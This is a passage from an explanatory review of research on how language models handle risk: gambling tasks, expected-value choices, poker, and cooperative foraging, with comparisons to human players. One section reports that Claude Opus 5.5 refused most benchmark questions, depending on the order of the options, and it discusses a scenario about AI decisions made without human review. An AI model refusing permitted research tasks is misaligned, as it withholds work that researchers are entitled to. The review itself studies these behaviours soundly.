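The researchers used readouts to estimate where the model "believed" it was, and whether it had the key and the door was open. To estimate what it wanted, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to the values that would best explain them. Here it gave each position a value g, such that the model was more likely to move to positions with higher values. The belief-action gap is the expected value that a move gives up:

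gap = (highest expected g from any move) − (expected g from the move it made)

Suppose a player thinks there is a 70% chance that she is in cell A and a 30% chance that she is in cell B. Moving right leads to a position worth 2 from A and 0 from B, for an average of 1.4. Moving up leads to a position worth 1 from either cell. If she moves up, the gap between her move and the better one is 0.4, even if her belief about her location is reasonable.

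The model's moves were more consistent with its estimated beliefs and values after it had reasoned. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after reasoning. But the readouts used to estimate its beliefs became less accurate. On positions that the researchers hadn't used to fit them, the readouts identified the model's exact location 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards.

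These estimates are rough. The values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions. The researchers fitted the two sets of values separately, so part of the fall in the gap could reflect a difference in scale. The second readout used only the last three tokens of the reasoning, so it may have missed information about the model's location stored elsewhere.

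Simpler evidence comes from three moves in which the model walked into a wall. When the researchers asked it about the same grid, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. But they asked in a separate run, so the question may have made the model check the grid more carefully than it had before moving.

The study also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. Across 682 changes of preference, the model's answers to six questions about the grid switched between right and wrong only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct, so mistakes about the facts those questions covered did not cause these 66 changes.

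The written reasoning had much more influence. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model switched in every case where its eventual move had a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time. The added sentence was close to an instruction, though, so this result doesn't show that correcting a fact would work as well.

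Adding a direction to the hidden states of the last few reasoning tokens produced the intended move only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random direction. Lee and colleagues may have had more success because they changed the hidden states of every token in the prompt and the reply. In the grid, the model could still draw on the prompt and the earlier reasoning, which the researchers had left unchanged.

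### Linking a large bet to a belief in control

These studies make it harder to attribute a large bet to a false belief in control. Even if researchers found an inflated estimate in a model, they would still have to show that it affected the bet. None of the three studies measured the model's estimate of its chance of winning and then changed that estimate.

One easy test would be to ask Gemma for its chance of winning while adding the direction that raises its bets. The prompt should leave out the odds so that Gemma can't copy them. If its estimate stays the same while its bets grow, the direction probably works through something other than Gemma's estimate of the odds. If both rise, the direction might be changing the estimate, or it might be making Gemma give larger numbers in general. Asking for its chance of losing would help tell these apart, because a general tendency to give larger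 numbers would raise that answer too.

A better test would build a direction from the odds instead of the bets. Researchers could give a model prompts that differ only in whether the chance of winning is high or low. They would express that chance in several ways so that the direction doesn't just represent particular digits. They would then add the direction to the model's activations during a game with fixed odds. If the model's stated chance of winning and its bets both rose, that would be evidence that its estimate of the odds drives its bets.

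They could then use the direction to test for an illusion of control. If the model has this illusion, picking one of the three identical boxes should change its hidden state the way a higher chance of winning would, and being given a box should not. If the model also bet more on a box it picked than on one it was given, and removing that change eliminated the difference in bets, a false belief in control would be a good explanation for the larger bet.

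## How models compare with people and with one another

Li and colleagues gave the Cambridge Gambling Task to five models from 2024 and 2025 and to 120 people in Xi'an, whose average age was about 18. In the task, players bet points on which colour of box hides a coin. The people bet about a quarter of their points when six boxes were one colour and four the other, and much more as the odds improved. Most of the models bet close to the same share of their points whatever the odds.

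| Model | Usual bet | Total score compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | About 90% at all odds | Higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 90% at all odds | Higher |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 60% | Higher |
| GPT-4o | Mostly below 50% | About the same |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mostly under 30%, more at the best odds | Lower |

All five models also picked the more common colour almost every time. People often failed to, especially when the split was close.

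### Why betting 90% every time scores well

The biggest bettors did well partly because of how the game counted points. It had eight phases of eight rounds, and everyone's points reset to 100 at the start of each phase.

If each of the eight possible splits comes up once per phase, a player who always bets 95% of her points on the more common colour wins all eight rounds in about 9% of phases. She finishes those phases with roughly 20,900 points. One loss leaves her with about 540 points, and two losses, her median result, leave her with about 14. She averages about 2,060 points per phase, and 93% of that average comes from the phases with no losses.

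A second player bets close to the Kelly share, which means 25% at 6 to 4, 50% at 7 to 3 and 8 to 2, and 75% at 9 to 1. Her median phase ends with about 485 points and her average is about 690. She does far better than the first player in a typical phase but usually loses the game, because the first player has a 54% chance of at least one perfect phase in eight. A single perfect phase scores nearly four times the second player's average total for all eight.

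An agent's budget doesn't reset every eight rounds. If the first player had to carry her balance over, it would typically shrink to about a seventh of its size every eight rounds, even though each of her bets has a positive expected value.

Li and colleagues note that failing to adjust bets to the odds is a sign of addiction or depression in people. That interpretation doesn't apply to o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, because a player who cares only about her expected score should bet the maximum at every split. GPT-4o's moderate, nearly constant bets are harder to defend, because they fit neither that rule nor the Kelly criterion.

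Li and colleagues also fitted a formula to the bets, and according to it all five models treated likely outcomes as even likelier than they were. Leaving aside any preference for one colour, GPT-4o's average fitted value turns a 60% chance into 88%, compared with 77% for people's average. These figures may not show overconfidence, because nobody asked the models to estimate their chances, and the formula uses one number both for how often a player picks a colour and for how likely she thinks it is to win. A player who always picks red because it is the better guess will therefore seem almost certain of winning.

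### Reasoning and conversational models

The two models that bet around 90% are both reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that such models behave differently from conversational ones across a wider set of gambles. They had 360 people in the United States and 20 models choose between two gambles at a time. The researchers used only three basic pairs, but they varied the order of the options, presented the amounts as gains or losses, and asked for different kinds of explanation.

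The researchers then correlated each player's choices with those of an imaginary player who always picks the option with the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.86 and 1. The conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below 0.5.

People scored only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. The conversational models weren't much like people either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42.

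Inconsistency seems to explain more of the conversational models' low scores than any preference for risk does. They often changed their answers when the options swapped places or when gains became losses, and people did so less. When Ge and colleagues fitted a standard model of risky choice, most of the conversational and reasoning models showed similar risk preferences, but the reasoning models were much more reliable at picking the option they seemed to value more.

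But these fitted numbers depend heavily on the version of the formula. One version gives people a risk preference of 0.87 and another gives them 0.04, on a scale where 1 is neutral and values near 0 mean extreme risk aversion. Both fit about equally well, but the first does so by treating people's decisions about losses as almost random.

Ge and colleagues think training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the split. Their best evidence comes from pairs of Qwen and Olmo models of the same size, where the version trained for reasoning was much closer to expected value. The models in such pairs can also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mathematical training.

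Most models came closer to expected value when they had to explain their choice in one sentence, but asking conversational models for a mathematical explanation often moved them away from it again. The study didn't separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it, and an explanation written afterwards can't improve the choice.

### When the odds appear only as past results

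Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past results. For a gamble that pays $100 with a 70% chance, a player might see fifteen results of $100 and five of $0.

All seven leading models then moved away from expected value. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, and the conversational models much further. Most of the smaller open-weight reasoning models also shifted a lot. People, by contrast, moved closer to expected value.

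The models' choices and people's choices also became more alike. For the reasoning models, this was probably because people's choices had moved towards the models', not because the models had adopted human habits.

Some of the shift away from expected value may be due to the lists themselves. An outcome with a 5% chance is missing from 36% of random lists of 20 results, so even a careful reader will sometimes prefer the wrong gamble. Many models did come closer to expected value with 100 results than with 20.

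A model that turns down a losing bet when it can read the odds might still accept the same bet from a slot machine with a hidden win rate, where it has only a record of wins and losses.

### Whether a model has a stable attitude to risk

We can use one gamble to predict a model's behaviour elsewhere only if its attitude to risk carries over. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six models and 100 people on three tasks: flying a drone in uncertain wind, deciding how urgently patients need care, and investing money. The models and people first rated how risky each situation was, then chose one of five levels of caution. The researchers fitted a curve that predicts the decision from the rating. The curve is high for those who act boldly even in situations they rate as dangerous.

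Each model was fairly consistent within a task. At similar risk ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time, while Grok 4, the least consistent model, did so 80% of the time. The six models ranked in the same order from most cautious to boldest in the medical and investment tasks. In the drone task, five of them kept that order, but Grok 4 moved from most cautious to boldest.

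Sun and colleagues report that the rankings agree perfectly when they leave out Grok 4. Excluding an exception after seeing the results usually makes a finding look stronger than it is, but this matters less here. Random rankings would agree this well less than once in 2,000 tries, even if any one model could be removed, so the order of the other five models is probably real. How sharply a model reacted to rising danger was less stable and depended on the task.

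This method measures risk attitude separately from overconfidence, so an overconfident model can appear to have an ordinary attitude to risk. Suppose a drone has a 60% chance of crashing, but the model flying it rates the danger as low and continues. Continuing is a normal response to low danger, so the model's curve doesn't show that it misjudged the odds.

Poker better shows how models respond when risk costs more, although skill matters and the odds aren't fixed. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six models from 2026 played Texas Hold'em, with no human players for comparison. At tables with six copies of the same model, GPT-5.4 chose to play about 45% of its hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro played between 18% and 23%. Most models kept their style at mixed tables, but GPT-5.4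 became bolder and Gemini more cautious.

Rong and colleagues then increased the big blind, a forced bet that players take turns paying, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200. Everyone still started with 1,000 chips. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted most, and the share of hands it played fell by nearly 5 percentage points with each increase. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often, while Gemini hardly changed.

Playing fewer hands isn't necessarily more careful, because players take turns paying the big and small blinds even if they always fold. The small blind is normally half the big one, so at a big blind of 200, a player who folds every hand loses about 300 chips on each trip round the table and runs out of her 1,000 chips during the fourth. The models that withdrew most may have understood that each hand now cost more, but they didn't necessarily play better.

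When the researchers gave one player fewer chips than the others, most models played that position more cautiously. The player had started with fewer chips rather than losing them and had nothing to win back, so this result doesn't conflict with the evidence that models keep betting after losses.

### Similar averages from different behaviour

At the tables with six copies of one model, every model won about 17% of its hands. This was almost inevitable, since six identical players were sharing the wins. Despite their similar overall win rates, the models played differently. Gemini won 81% of the hands it entered and gained an average of 28 chips per win, while GPT-5.4 won only 40% of the hands it entered but gained an average of 413 chips per win.

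The difference showed at the mixed tables, where GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini won 8%. But we can't tell from these figures which model made more money, because the average gains leave out the hands each model lost.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, which compared pairs of agents with pairs of people. They gave 800 copies of Llama-3.3-70B different personalities and had them play a game that 764 people had already played. Players pick one of nine places to look for food. The later places offer more food but a greater chance of capture by a predator, which players have to learn from experience. After 120 rounds alone, each player plays 60 with a partner. Both partners pick a place, go to the midpoint between their picks, and share a doubled reward or loss equally.

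Suppose she wants to end up at place 4 and expects her partner to pick place 7. She should pick place 1 to get her way, because the midpoint is then 4. If she moves towards 7 instead, she is making a real concession.

On average, people and agents both moved towards their partners. The details were quite different.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Partner who moved further | The bolder one | The more cautious one |
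| Adjustment to the gap between partners | −0.371 | −0.076 |
| Adjustment to the partner's last move | −0.147 | −0.016 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Extra credit for successes over blame for failures | 0.081 | 0.031 |
| Extra responsibility for a bolder choice, after success | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Extra responsibility for a bolder choice, after capture | 0.066 | 0.036 |

More negative numbers in the second and third rows mean a stronger adjustment. People responded to the distance between them and to each other's latest moves. The agents ended up closer together, though they responded little to either.

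The last three rows show how much of the result players attributed to themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both groups took more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the agents did so less. This could increase overconfidence if players learn from their wins and explain away their losses.

People held the bolder partner especially responsible after a capture, whereas agents linked boldness to responsibility more strongly after a success. An agent like this might credit itself for a risky choice that worked and learn too little from one that failed. But the agents' judgements about responsibility had little connection with how much they compromised, so we can't assume they affect what the agents do.

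The personalities had a large effect. Playing alone, the cautious agents chose place 3.1 on average, and the predator caught them in 15% of rounds. The risk-loving agents chose place 7.2 on average, and it caught them in 58%. The risk-loving agents still had the highest average reward, 14.7 per round against 7.7 for the cautious agents, so their risk-taking wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Llama was more cautious than people when its prompt included no personality, choosing place 4.3 on average compared with 4.9 for people. Its copies also differed from one another about half as much as people did. The agents with personalities averaged 5.5, higher than people, mostly because the researchers made half of them risk-loving.

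### Newer models are closer to risk neutral

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 and looked for the point where the model stopped gambling. A player who cares only about expected value gambles when the sure amount is 9 and is indifferent at 10. If she takes the sure 10, her switching point is 9.5, halfway between 9 and 10. A lower switching point means more risk aversion.

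GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, the last of which is almost exactly neutral. The smaller versions didn't improve as steadily, but by GPT-5.6 they were all within half a token of neutral. The models' built-in reasoning was off in these tests, so longer thinking can't fully explain the improvement.

Answers also became more stable. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely reacted to dozens of changes in wording and layout. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both trends have the same cause. A model that calculates the expected value and acts on it will give the same answer whatever the wording. Earlier GPT models were indeed closer to risk-neutral when they could reason before answering or see all the sure amounts together, which both make the calculation easier.

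The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using realistic scenarios as well as tokens. In six families, the newer model followed expected value more often. The older models could usually do the arithmetic. When they turned down the better gamble, they had often calculated the expected value correctly but given more weight to the scenario. When the GPT models followed expected value, 35% of GPT-4o's replies ignored the scenario, compared with 93% of GPT-5.6's. Two other language models classified these replies, and a model's written reasons may not be its real ones.

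A model can answer consistently without being risk-neutral. In scenarios where a bad result would close a bridge or trigger the seizure of a bank, some models refused the gamble however it was worded. They seem to have followed a different simple rule of never risking that outcome.

Claude Opus 5 went against the trend. It was the least stable of the four leading models in the wording tests, although a sentence in the paper describes it as the most stable. It was also strongly risk averse in six of the realistic scenarios. In one, an AI system could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. The gamble averages 45, but Opus 5 chose the 14. Mikaelson and colleagues count this as risk aversion, but Opus 5 wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. If it didn't want more of them, it wasn't avoiding risk by turning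 down the gamble.

Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. In the same scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the safe option came first.

Even the models closest to neutral resembled people in some ways. All four leading models tested with larger sums became more cautious as the average payout rose from $10 to $10 million, just as people become more risk averse when real stakes grow. GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to giving up about 8% of the average payout for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%. Sonnet 5 would therefore accept about $7.6 million for certain instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average. The smaller Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick showed no such change.

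Five of the nine models were more cautious with a person's tokens than with their own. Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 switched at almost the same point for both. Llama 4 Maverick took slightly more risk than a neutral player with its own tokens, switching at 10.44, but not with a person's.

The model made the choice in every version, and only the person or system receiving the tokens changed. The comparison therefore tests the effect of whose money is at stake, whereas the human wager experiments described earlier varied who picked the gamble. For this reason, the results do not necessarily show that models take more risk when they are personally involved.

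### What the trend means for results from 2024 and 2025

Many results on gambling by language models come from small models released in 2024 and 2025. When the prompt gives the odds of a losing slot machine, a model that maximises expected value won't play. The high bankruptcy rates that Lee and colleagues found are therefore probably a poor guide to what the leading 2026 models would do in that version of the game.

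None of these six studies tested that prediction. Mikaelson and colleagues used single choices with a 50% chance, so their models had no losses to recover, no stakes to set and no targets to chase. A model that rejects one bad gamble might still behave differently after twenty rounds.

A model's release date is only a rough guide to how closely its choices follow expected value. Claude Haiku 4.5 is newer than DeepSeek-R1, but its choices were much further from expected value. Size also matters, since within each GPT generation the larger models were more stable than the smaller ones. A small conversational model from 2026 could still behave more like the older models than like GPT-5.6 Sol.

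Risk neutrality does not make a model's beliefs accurate. The 2026 models that Kaddour and colleagues tested still badly overestimated their own code. If such a model also maximises expected value, a small error in its estimate of the odds can lead to a very large bet.

At the slot machine that wins 30% of the time, for example, a player who estimated her chance of winning at 33.5% would stake only 0.25% of her money if she followed the Kelly formula, but all of it if she cared only about expected value.
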